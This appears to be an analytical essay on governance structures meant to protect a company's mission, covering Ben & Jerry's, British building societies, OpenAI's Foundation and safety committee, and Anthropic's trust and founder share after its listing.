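The old foundation lost its funding of about $5 million a year in 2025, after Unilever said the foundation's trustees were resisting an audit. It plans to suspend operations on 31 December 2026 unless it wins in court, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (2026). Harvey's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored* (2026) quotes Magnum as saying it is "firmly committed" to funding the foundation. At the start of December, Cohen was still campaigning against the owner.

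Each side accuses the other of something close to capture. Unilever described Mittal as "recklessly" focused on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and a watchdog group complained to the tax authorities about a $104,000 payment from the foundation, where she was a trustee, to a nonprofit she ran. Mittal is suing both companies for defamation and says they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. The former directors say Magnum inherited a duty to respect the board's independence and illegally took the board over. The courts have not settled either dispute.

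### Can guardians do too much?

Most critics of mission guardians expect them to do too little and give way to founders, investors and employees with shares. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen but argue that guardians can also do too much, because nobody can dismiss them for a reckless decision or design a bonus that rewards "benefiting humanity". Guardians may therefore hurt both investors and their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

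They count Ben & Jerry's as one example, because its board's attempt to end sales in the West Bank made those sales permanent. They see OpenAI's failed dismissal of Altman in 2023 as another. They think Anthropic faces less risk because its shareholders have a failsafe, though they accept that the failsafe also makes its guardians more likely to do too little.

Their point about succession is persuasive. The independent directors of 2000 had already served quietly on the old board, and Unilever could not have predicted who would replace them twenty years later. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, that anyone designing such a structure should "imagine successors who are not as congenial". The same advice applies to founders with special voting shares and to investors.

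Three companies are too few to show how often guardians fail. By mid-2026 they had spent a combined 30 years or so under guardians, excluding the years of open conflict at Ben & Jerry's, and had had two breakdowns. If breakdowns happen at random and at a steady rate, those figures are consistent with anything from one every four years to one every 120. The assumption of a steady rate is doubtful, because an ice cream brand and an AI laboratory have little in common.

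The size of the harm is also uncertain. The dispute was clearly expensive, but nobody has separated its cost from Unilever's other troubles. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but it published disappointing results at about the same time. Its chief executive announced his departure more than a year later, after a failed attempt to buy another company's consumer health business. New York's pension fund sold $111 million of Unilever shares, less than 0.1% of a company worth about $150 billion. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes in the paper.

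Whether the guardians defeated their own mission depends on what they wanted. They failed to stop the sales, but they won money for Palestinian farmers, and Fried and Reiter concede that taking a stand may have mattered more to the guardians than succeeding. The twenty years before 2021 also matter. In *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, van den Hoek (2025) concluded that the independent board had been "surprisingly resilient" and had protected the mission far better than contractual promises had. Less than a year after she published, none of the board's old members remained.

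Each account may be right about a different period. The board kept its independence while Unilever accepted its right to choose its own members, and lost it when a new owner changed who was eligible. The agreement appeared to require a majority of the independent directors to remove one of them. If Magnum's bylaw change proves lawful, a single shareholder could in fact do so. Anyone assessing a guardian should therefore check who can change its members' terms and qualifications, as well as who elects and dismisses them.

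### British building societies and the price of a vote

British building societies, which take savings and lend money for homes, relied on a very broad electorate to protect their purpose, rather than on guardians who answer to nobody. A building society has no outside shareholders because its savers and borrowers are its members, and each member has one vote regardless of how much money is in their account.

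A 1986 law let building societies convert into ordinary companies if their members agreed. Members who voted for conversion received windfalls of free shares or cash from reserves that earlier generations had built up. For example, if a society had a million members and £1 billion in reserves, conversion would pay each member £1,000 immediately. Staying mutual might save each member £20 a year through better interest rates, or only £400 over twenty years. Members therefore have a reason to sell the institution even if no small group deceives them, and future savers and borrowers have no vote.

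Outsiders, whom the press called carpetbaggers, opened accounts purely to collect windfalls. At Bradford & Bingley, a plumber named Stephen Major proposed conversion in 1999 against the board's wishes, and the members backed him. Ten building societies gave up mutual ownership between 1989 and 2000.

| Society | Year it left mutual ownership | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Abbey National | 1989 | The Spanish bank Santander bought it in 2004 |
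| Cheltenham & Gloucester | 1995 | Sold directly to Lloyds |
| National & Provincial | 1996 | Sold directly to Abbey National |
| Alliance & Leicester | 1997 | Santander bought it in 2008 |
| Bristol & West | 1997 | Sold directly to Bank of Ireland |
| Halifax | 1997 | Merged with Bank of Scotland in 2001; Lloyds took over the group in 2009 as it neared collapse |
| Northern Rock | 1997 | Suffered a bank run in 2007; the government nationalised it in 2008 |
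| Woolwich | 1997 | Barclays bought it in 2000 |
| Birmingham Midshires | 1999 | Sold directly to Halifax |
| Bradford & Bingley | 2000 | The government took over its loans in 2008; Santander bought its branches and savings accounts |

None of the ten building societies that converted into companies is still independent. Conversion probably contributed to the worst failures. The law makes a building society raise at least half its funding from members' savings, and Northern Rock, once free of that rule, borrowed heavily from financial markets. But the Dunfermline Building Society stayed mutual and still collapsed in 2009 after risky commercial lending.

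Northern Rock also shows the weakness of a charity that depends on a company for its income. When the bank converted, it set up a foundation with a right to about 5% of its yearly profits. The foundation became a major donor in north-east England but closed within a decade of the bank's failure. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation similarly depended on a single payer.

Nationwide, the largest building society, protected itself from conversion by requiring new members, from November 1997, to assign any future windfall to charity. Existing members kept their rights, and in 1998 they came close to voting for conversion. New members had nothing to gain from a sale, so carpetbaggers lost interest and the share of voters with a financial motive shrank each year. Other societies adopted similar rules, and no large society has converted since 2000.

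The rule let everyone keep their vote but removed the private reward for using it against the institution, which is consistent with Acemoglu and Robinson's model. It also worked because Nationwide acted early enough for new members to become a majority. An AI developer would find such a rule much harder to introduce if its employees and investors already held valuable shares, because they would have to give up money they already expected.

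Charity assignment did not make Nationwide's managers more accountable. In 2024 the society bought the bank Virgin Money for about £2.9 billion without giving its members a vote. Some members petitioned for one, but the law did not require it.

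## Public benefit corporation law and the documents behind OpenAI's nonprofit control

Ben & Jerry's independent directors were supposed to protect the company's mission but had no dependable way to do so in court. Delaware's law on public benefit corporations (PBCs) has a similar weakness, because the people a company promises to benefit cannot enforce the promise. OpenAI's October 2025 documents go further than the law requires by keeping a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the company and giving two state attorneys general a continuing role.

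### A duty to balance three interests

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people affected by the company, and its stated public benefit. Neither the statute nor the Delaware courts have specified how much weight each deserves. Fried and Reiter point out that directors could give profit a third of the weight, or a fifth; by the same reasoning, they could give it nine-tenths.

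Suppose that delaying a new model by three months would cost shareholders $500 million but give outside researchers time to look for dangerous flaws. The board could say it had balanced the three interests whether it delayed the model or released it. Its decision meets the legal standard if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and chose something that a person of "ordinary, sound judgment" could approve. Owning shares in the company does not usually count as a conflict.

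Directors who fail even this test will rarely have to pay damages. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyal or dishonest ones, and OpenAI's charter does so. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director who has no conflict of interest but gets the balance wrong does not count as disloyal or dishonest under this rule. A court could still order a board to change course, but shareholders have less reason to sue when they can't recover money.

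The reporting rules are also light. At least every two years, the board must send shareholders a statement on how well the company has promoted its public benefit. The board sets the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, then assesses the results itself. It doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless the company's charter or bylaws require that. By contrast, the audits that reduced corruption in Indonesia and Brazil were independent.

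### Who may sue

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

For a listed company worth $1.5 trillion, a 2% stake would be worth $30 billion, which few investors could afford. The $2 million alternative is only about 0.00013% of the company. OpenAI is still unlisted, so at a valuation of $1.25 trillion its shareholders would need a combined $25 billion of shares to sue. A stock market listing would cut this to $2 million and make the legal duty much easier to enforce, even though selling shares to the public is often seen as a threat to a company's mission.

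The lower threshold doesn't give anyone a good reason to sue. A shareholder who forced the company to delay a profitable model would probably lower the value of his shares, and he would pay the legal costs while others shared any benefit, as Olson's theory predicts. A well-funded campaign group could buy $2 million of shares and sue out of conviction. But if it sued on the company's behalf, as shareholders usually do, it would generally need to have owned shares when the board made the decision. Investors could also use the right to sue to argue that the board was giving up too much profit.

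Members of the public have no such right. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the company's public benefit or are affected by its conduct. Someone harmed by a rushed release might have a claim against the company under other laws, such as those on defective products, but could not sue its directors for failing to balance the three interests. The practical argument for this limit is that if anyone could sue over a company's promise to benefit all of humanity, its directors could face a lawsuit over almost every decision. But the limit also leaves enforcement to stockholders, the group whose financial interests most often conflict with the mission.

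### Leaving the form

Shareholders can also vote to drop PBC status. Delaware lowered the vote for becoming or ceasing to be a PBC from two-thirds of the outstanding shares to a majority, according to Skadden's *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations* (2020). The current PBC subchapter contains no special voting rule, so the ordinary procedure for changing a charter applies, in which the board proposes the change and a majority approves it. Delaware's latest company law changes, effective 1 August 2026, did not change the subchapter, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026).

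The vote is therefore a weak barrier if the board and the largest investors agree. A company can build a stronger barrier into its charter, as OpenAI has done by requiring the Foundation's approval. The statute also forbids a nonprofit without shareholders, such as the Foundation, from merging with a PBC, so OpenAI's leaders could not end the Foundation's control by merging it into the business.

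Public benefit status means little when one person controls a company, as Elon Musk's xAI shows. Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025, using Nevada records, that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its founding purpose. Since xAI was a Nevada company, its history does not test Delaware's voting rule. But the change did not become widely known for more than a year, which suggests that the public cannot count on learning of such decisions in time to object.

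There is little good evidence on whether public benefit corporation status changes how companies behave. Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon, two law professors whom Fried and Reiter cite, doubted in 2021 that it could turn directors away from maximising shareholder value. Its effect would be hard to test fairly because founders choose the status themselves, as with independent boards.

### The share that controls OpenAI

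The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through special stock called Class N. As long as the Foundation keeps at least one of these shares, it has a majority of the votes in elections of directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the Foundation describes the power to appoint directors as belonging solely to the Foundation's board. It also gives that board the power to remove directors, but does not describe that power as "sole".

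That missing word explains why accounts of the restructuring seemed to conflict. The Foundation can remove a director without anyone else's consent. Other shareholders can also remove directors, but they need a two-thirds vote and can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, which is two directors on a board of seven.

Sources differ on whose shares count towards the two-thirds vote needed for removal. Fried and Reiter read the company's charter as excluding the Foundation's shares. If so, and if votes matched the ownership shares of October 2025, removal would need about 49 of the other holders' 74 percentage points. Microsoft held 27 and could block a removal by itself, because the rest held only 47. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by critics of the reorganisation, treats the Foundation's 26% as an obstacle to removal. If those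 shares do count, removal without the Foundation's support would need about 67 of the other holders' 74 points, or about nine-tenths of their votes.

On either reading, the Foundation could immediately replace a director who was removed. Fried and Reiter therefore think the removal power has little effect. It could still matter if a director feared a public dismissal, or if investors kept removing the directors most committed to the mission, but investors would have to organise a large vote each time to achieve very little.

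The Foundation also has vetoes that protect its control from indirect attack. Without its written approval, OpenAI Group cannot:

- change its public benefit or its corporate governance guidelines;
- sell the company or its material assets;
- issue more Class N shares;
- create most kinds of new stock with votes in director elections;
- amend its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of Class N shares.

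These vetoes stop a bare majority from issuing new votes to its allies and then using them to change the rules. They would also make it harder to remove guardians by changing a subsidiary's bylaws, as Magnum did at Ben & Jerry's. The vetoes have an exception for Class B shares, which OpenAI can issue to pay for acquisitions. Those shares could not outvote Class N in an election, though they might add to the votes to remove a director.

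The main way the Foundation could lose control is by surrendering its Class N shares, a decision the memorandum leaves to the Foundation's board. The board chooses its own members and had eight directors in late 2025. If all eight voted, five could replace every director of the public benefit corporation. They could also vote to end the Foundation's control, though the attorneys general could challenge that in court.

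### What the safety committee may do

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases its models. It can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit a release. A contract with OpenAI Group gives the committee the right to approve or reject the company's actions on safety and security.

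Outsiders cannot tell exactly how far this right extends. The memorandum refers to powers that the nonprofit's board granted on 15 September 2024 and to "current practice" before the restructuring. Not For Private Gain noted that the 2024 document was not public. California's attorney general must receive the contract and any material amendments, but the memorandum does not require OpenAI to publish them.

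The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He also receives the information the company regularly gives its directors, along with anything else it gives them about safety. This access is an advantage, but executives decide much of what reaches the directors. If they kept a worrying test result from the company's board, the chair would not receive it under this clause.

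Another clause requires OpenAI Group to provide, without charge, the research, technology and employees that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, so it does not need the executives' agreement. The guardians at Ben & Jerry's, who had no staff or budget of their own, would have benefited greatly from such a clause. However, somebody at the Foundation has to know what to ask for. Not For Private Gain argued that part-time directors could not oversee thousands of employees without full-time staff and outside experts.

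### When only the mission counts

OpenAI's charter replaces the usual balancing duty on safety and security issues. On these issues, directors of OpenAI Group "must solely consider the Mission" and may not consider shareholders' financial interests. In the earlier example, they would have to ignore the $500 million that shareholders would lose from a delay. The charter also protects directors from liability for following this rule, so investors could not claim damages from them.

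The rule removes one reason for releasing a risky model but leaves others. Because OpenAI's mission is so broad, a director could sincerely argue that an early release would help sick people sooner, that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead, or even that the company needs the revenue to fund its safety research. These arguments might be right, and a court would struggle to tell when a director was using them to disguise a concern for profit.

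The scope of "safety and security" is also unclear. The attorneys general counted every decision by the safety committee as falling within it. Fried and Reiter think that many AI projects involve some safety issue, which would let directors apply the rule widely. Not For Private Gain criticized the rule for not explicitly covering other decisions in which profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying. If OpenAI spent money opposing a safety law, its directors could treat the spending as an ordinary business decision and weigh the shareholders' interests.

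OpenAI must also publish its older charter of principles, which is separate from its legal charter. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a careful rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. According to Not For Private Gain, this promise does not legally bind the company because it is not in the certificate of incorporation. A director who wanted to keep the promise would have a good argument for doing so, but nobody could rely on it as they could on the Class N share.

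### The same people on two boards

When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. Only Zico Kolter, who chaired the safety committee, did not. The memorandum gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who were not on the Group board. If the Foundation kept eight directors, six could still serve on both boards, and five are enough for a majority.

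Directors who sit on both boards must serve the charitable mission when acting for the Foundation, but must balance it with shareholders' interests when acting for OpenAI Group, except on safety and security. These directors must take yearly training on the difference. The company's chief compliance officer helps provide it, so the company helps train the people who oversee it.

Most of OpenAI Group's directors must also be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgement. The company's own board decides who meets this standard. A director with investments in an OpenAI supplier, for example, could count as independent if the board considered the connection harmless.

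This overlap could turn a safeguard into a tool for capture. Not For Private Gain argued that if most Foundation directors were loyal mainly to the company, their power to choose its board would only strengthen them against large shareholders such as Microsoft. It cited a *Financial Times* report from February 2025 that OpenAI had considered special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly as a defence against a takeover bid by Musk. The power to choose the company's board can protect the mission from investors or protect incumbents from being replaced, depending on whom the Foundation appoints, and the documents leave that choice to the existing directors.

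### What the attorneys general can see and stop

No public official enforces an ordinary PBC's mission, but two can enforce OpenAI's, because the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise the charity that controls it. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. In principle, either official could go to court if the Foundation kept directors who were undermining the mission, or if its safety committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

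The agreement with California also requires members of a Foundation committee to be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company executives to be available every quarter. OpenAI Group must publish a report on its mission at least once a year, whereas Delaware's statute would allow it to report every two years and only to shareholders.

The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, or a charter amendment that materially weakens its special shares. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal and have the Foundation pay the reasonable costs. If the notice leaves out material facts, it does not count as filed.

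But the agreement gives the attorney general notice of these changes, not a veto. To stop one, he would have to rely on his general powers over charities or persuade a court that the change broke the agreement. Three weeks is also a short time to prepare such a case, given that the two states spent about a year examining the original restructuring. OpenAI could reduce this problem by consulting the states early, as it did then, but a board that wanted to act quickly would have no reason to.

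California also has an economic stake in OpenAI. The agreement's opening paragraphs cite the thousands of jobs OpenAI has created in the state and its annual economic impact of more than a billion dollars. OpenAI agreed to keep both headquarters in California, subject to its directors' legal duties, and must give notice before moving either. An attorney general considering a lawsuit would know that the company might leave or slow its hiring. A stronger version of this conflict made the Dutch States General a poor enforcer against the East India Company. Delaware's separate role helps, though Delaware also earns money from the companies that register there.

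### What could expire or change

The agreement with California has no expiry date. It ends only if both parties consent in writing, so OpenAI cannot withdraw on its own, but a future attorney general could agree to end it. How hard each protection in the agreement is to change depends on where OpenAI has written it down.

| Protection | Where it is written | How it could change |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation's power to appoint the company's directors | Company charter | The Foundation gives up its Class N shares or approves an amendment |
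| The company's mission and the mission-only rule for safety | Company charter | The company amends its charter with the Foundation's written approval |
| The safety committee's right to approve company actions | Contract between the Foundation and the company | The two sides amend the contract and inform California |
| Two Foundation directors who are not on the company's board, and yearly public reports | Commitments to both attorneys general | California and the Foundation can agree in writing to end their agreement, but Delaware would still have its own commitments |

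OpenAI agreed that the safety committee "will continue to have" the authority to halt a release, so abolishing that power would break the agreement. But the Foundation can make other material changes to the committee's authority if it tells the attorney general beforehand. For example, it could narrow the kinds of product the committee reviews. A dispute over whether this went too far would have to go to court.

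Almost every route in the table passes through the Foundation's board. This protects the mission well against investors acting alone, but much less well if the people who run the Foundation change their minds, and most of them also run the company.

### Ownership and the listing plan

In October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI, Microsoft held 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held 47%. Share sales since then will have diluted these stakes, except for holders who bought more. OpenAI's draft listing document should eventually give exact figures, but the company filed it confidentially in June 2026 (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*).

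Dilution doesn't weaken the Foundation's power to choose directors, which comes from the Class N shares. But the Foundation's ordinary shares affect its incentives. Its 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies the whole company was worth $500 billion. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares, that pays out if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. If OpenAI issued no new shares, it would then be worth about $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain warned that this could tempt the safety committee to favour speed over caution.

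In exchange, the nonprofit lost its claim to all profits above a cap on investors' returns and its right to decide what to do with artificial general intelligence (AGI) once OpenAI had built it. Under the earlier structure, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could in theory have kept it off the market. To do that now, the nonprofit would have to act through its safety committee or replace the company's directors.

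OpenAI has changed its plans to go public several times. In September 2026 Altman ruled out a listing that year and said safety should come first (Revell, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*, 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that by the start of December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027 and was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately. It had already lowered its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it had hoped.

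None of these reports mentions a change to the Foundation's powers. But companies often rewrite their charters when they list, and weak demand gives investors more leverage to ask for concessions. Any amendment that materially reduced the rights of the Class N shares would require the Foundation's approval and notice to California. The listing is therefore the next obvious point at which the attorneys general could learn whether 21 days is enough time.

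### Does the structure shield profit or free the guardians?

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, said that OpenAI's commitments would ensure the "ongoing primacy" of its public safety mission. The documents support her claim for safety and security decisions, where the charter ranks the mission above profit and a committee of the charity can stop a release. They are also much stronger than OpenAI's first proposal, under which the charity would have had no control over the business. Even Not For Private Gain, which argues that the restructuring contradicts OpenAI's charitable mission, called the outcome a substantial improvement on that plan.

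Goldblatt (2026) argues in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* that OpenAI has used the PBC form backwards. Delaware designed the form for ordinary businesses that wanted to add a public purpose, so it protects directors who give up profit to serve that purpose. OpenAI started with a public purpose and adopted the form to make the pursuit of profit legitimate. He argues that the form protects OpenAI's directors when they put making money ahead of the mission.

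Before the restructuring, OpenAI told investors that its duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. A director who chose revenue over the mission would have struggled to defend that choice. Today, except on safety and security matters, the director can reply that the law requires considering shareholders' interests. Goldblatt argues that the clause excusing directors from damages covers the decisions that most need policing, and that a mission as broad as OpenAI's gives courts no benchmark for judging how directors balance it against those interests.

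The mission-only rule answers part of this objection, because directors cannot use the balancing duty to excuse a dangerous release. Goldblatt's more worrying point is that steady commercial pressure may never trigger a formal check. If OpenAI gave its safety researchers a slightly smaller share of its computing power each year, each cut would be easy to defend, but the researchers would become less able to find the problems that would justify stopping a model. The committee could halt a release at any time, but might never see one that looked bad enough to stop.

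Goldblatt also thinks that leaders' convictions matter more than legal form. He compares how OpenAI and Anthropic responded to demands from the US Department of Defense in February 2026. He writes that OpenAI, which had the more elaborate structure, did not visibly resist, while Anthropic's leader resisted despite a serious commercial risk. One episode at two companies is too little evidence to separate the effect of conviction from that of differences in their contracts, customers and boards, but it is evidence against the idea that an elaborate structure is enough. Goldblatt still sees some value in structure because it can expose failures, give them consequences and give outsiders a chance to respond.

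Fried and Reiter have the opposite worry, that guardians will do too much, and they think the new duties barely restrain the Foundation's directors. The directors must ignore profit on safety questions and can give it very little weight on everything else. Fried and Reiter conclude that the risk of another breakdown like the one in 2023 remains and will probably grow as the board's membership changes. They do not claim to know whether independent guardians are good or bad for society.

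These two criticisms are compatible, because such a loose duty lets directors err in either direction. For now, most of the pressures on directors favour profit. The Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's share price, most of its directors also help run the business, and researchers could take an abandoned project to a rival. Fried and Reiter themselves doubt that the present directors will repeat what their predecessors did in 2023.

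The two mistakes would also meet very different resistance. If the Foundation's directors became reckless in pursuit of the mission, investors would lose money and employees could threaten to leave, as they did in 2023. But investors and many employees would gain if the directors became too willing to put profit first. The attorneys general would then be almost the only people with both a duty and a legal right to object, and Fried and Reiter doubt that they have the will, means or political influence to win.

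## The documents behind Anthropic's trust, founder share and employee vote

Two attorneys general supervise OpenAI's charity, but Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has no such supervisor. Its independence therefore depends on its own rules and on who can change them. Anthropic and its lawyers wrote most of those rules in 2023. When the company listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, it kept the trust but gave its founders and employees special powers.

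### The trust as designed in 2023

Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), the law already let its directors weigh the public interest against profit. In its 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company argued that this was not enough, because only shareholders could vote directors out and the law did not make directors answer to anyone on the public's behalf. Anthropic therefore created a trust to serve as a shareholder that elects directors but earns nothing from the company.

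The trust has the same purpose as the company. Its trustees have no financial stake, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, although the company picked the first trustees.

Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, which makes it easy to drop one who does the job badly, but that decision belongs to the other trustees. A majority of trustees fills each seat, so three of the five could presumably refuse to renew the other two. Genoa's podestà also served for one year, but he then faced auditors and had to leave the city. Anthropic's trustees can serve any number of terms, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026).

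Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who designed the trust, presented it as an attempt to fine-tune corporate governance. The trust gained its power in stages, which depended on the date and on how much money Anthropic had raised. This gradual start left time to find faults in an untested design. By February 2026 the trust had the right to elect four of the seven directors.

The trust also receives advance notice of some major actions. According to loops, under the charter in force before the listing these included the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and a change in the ownership of most of the shares. Notice is weaker than the written approval that OpenAI must get from its Foundation before it changes its mission or sells itself. Anthropic's trustees cannot forbid a transfer themselves, so they would have to persuade the directors they elected to stop it, or replace those directors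 in time.

The last part of the 2023 design was a failsafe that let a large majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Morley and his colleagues described it as protecting shareholders from trustees who misused their position. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained power, because the company would have more experience and the stakes would be higher. Anthropic's announcement did not give the thresholds. Critics objected that nobody could judge the failsafe without them, since a few big investors such as Amazon and Google might have had enough shares to use it.

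### Five classes of share

Since the listing, Anthropic has had five classes of share, three of which carry no right to profits.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes, the same as Class A |
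| T | The trust (one share) | The election and removal of four of the seven directors | No |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

According to Zinner, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the listing and Google owned 13.4%, so more than a quarter of the company belongs to two firms that cannot vote in ordinary elections. Anthropic has also put about 5% of its stock, worth about $70 billion at the listing price of $83 a share, into a Public Benefit Fund, whose shares also carry no votes.

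Class N limits the partners' formal power but not the power they have as suppliers. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure, and several of the companies that supply it also own Class N shares. Their contracts cover when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner points out that having such rights does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. A supplier that wanted to influence the company would still find a contract more useful than a vote the founders could override.

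The partners' Class N shares would generally become Class A shares, and gain votes, if sold to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its whole stake, the buyers would become a large group of voters, but they would still share the same 49.9% with the other Class A holders.

### Who elects the board

The general vote elects three of the seven directors, and the founders' share is large enough to decide all three elections. The October prospectus, which Lichtenberg quotes, warns that Class A shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Before the listing, ordinary shareholders elected two directors and investors with preferred shares elected one, so outside investors have lost the only seat reserved for them.

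The trust elects the other four directors, a majority of one, so it would lose its majority if it lost a single seat. Anthropic has put an extra check on one of the four. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report on the October draft, the trust needs approval from the board's nominating committee to fill this "designated" seat, or to remove its director without alleging misconduct. If the committee refuses, it can send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. In Zinner's account of the final prospectus, one trust seat also needs additional approval.

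The nominating committee therefore has a lot of influence, since employees vote only if it objects. Boards normally choose the members of their own committees, so a trust with four loyal directors could probably keep the committee friendly. The check becomes much stronger if one of those directors sides with the founders. Nasdaq usually requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts companies in which one holder has more than half the votes for directors. Anthropic says it is such a "controlled company", so it could give its executives seats on the committee.

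A vacancy can also leave the trust without a board majority. In October 2026 one of its four seats was empty, leaving three directors it had chosen and three it had not. The charter then in force let Dario Amodei, a founder and the chief executive, break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. The trust could have regained its majority by filling the seat.

### How the founders' share works

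The founders hold their share through a limited liability company, so none of them can vote it alone. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the company's initial members as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. Ben Mann is not among them, but Anthropic told Dina that it was still fair to call him a co-founder (*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, 2026).

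A majority of the remaining founders decides how to vote the share, so four are enough while all seven stay. If no majority agrees, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the Class A shareholders would decide the outcome. Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it, one abstains, and Class A shareholders favour it by 60% to 40%. The founders' 50.1 percentage points would split about 30 for and 20 against, and the proposal would pass with 60% of the total vote.

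As founders leave, fewer people are needed to control the founder share. Three founders can direct its 50.1% of the general vote if five remain, and two can if three remain. Those two could be the Amodeis, who are brother and sister. Each founder can also give away 98% of their own shares and keep a say in how the founder share is voted, so the people with this power may eventually have little money in the company.

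The founder share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained members for 90 days. The founders can also choose to give up control ten years after the listing, according to 凤凰网. But that option leaves the decision to the people who would lose power, so it doesn't set a deadline. Britain's Parliament could end the East India Company's monopoly by refusing to renew it when its term ended. Anthropic's public shareholders and trustees have no comparable date, and founders who stay could keep control for decades.

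After the founders' share expires, ordinary shareholders will elect the three directors that the founders now choose, and the trust will still elect four. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will then run Anthropic. The trust would certainly gain influence, but it would still exercise that influence by choosing directors. According to the October prospectus, the trust and its trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

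### How the trust could end

Whoever can end the trust or rewrite the agreement that governs it can undo its control of the board. The two relevant documents are the company's charter, which creates the Class T share, and the trust agreement, which sets out how the trustees should use it.

Before the listing, the charter allowed the share to be converted into ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several classes of shareholder. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a commentary on an earlier version of the charter, likewise found that the share would last indefinitely unless the trust agreed to convert it. Loops inferred that any way of dismantling the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement rather than the charter.

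Shareholders who could rewrite that agreement might not need to alter the share or take it from the trust. They could instead change how trustees are chosen or what trustees may do. Magnum similarly removed Ben & Jerry's guardians by changing who was eligible to serve on the board.

According to the Chinese summary, once the founders' control has ended, a very large majority of ordinary shareholders could vote to abolish the trust, or the trust could withdraw with the board's approval. However, TechCrunch was describing the October draft, and Anthropic could still revise the terms before the listing. A lower majority requirement for amendments could also leave the trust in existence but with little power. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that changing the structure is very difficult and needs substantial agreement from several parties.

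Voluntary withdrawal could be the easier route. If the trustees can decide on it by majority, it would need three of their five votes. The board would also have to approve, but the trustees elect four of its seven directors, so a small group that controlled the trust could appoint willing directors and then give up the trust's powers. At OpenAI, five Foundation directors could try something similar, but two attorneys general could challenge them in court. At Anthropic, the 2023 design gave the right to sue to the company and its long-standing shareholders, who might welcome the end of the trust.

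### What four founders can do

Suppose four of the seven founders want Anthropic to release models faster, and the trust and its four directors disagree. The four founders can direct the Class F share to elect three directors who support them. They can also defeat any ordinary shareholder proposal, or pass one even if everyone else who votes opposes it.

The founders cannot use the general vote to dismiss the trust's directors. They also cannot change the charter by themselves, because in Delaware the board must normally propose a change before shareholders vote on it. The trust's four directors are a majority of the board, so they could refuse to propose a change if they vote together. The founders could in turn reject an amendment or merger that those directors proposed.

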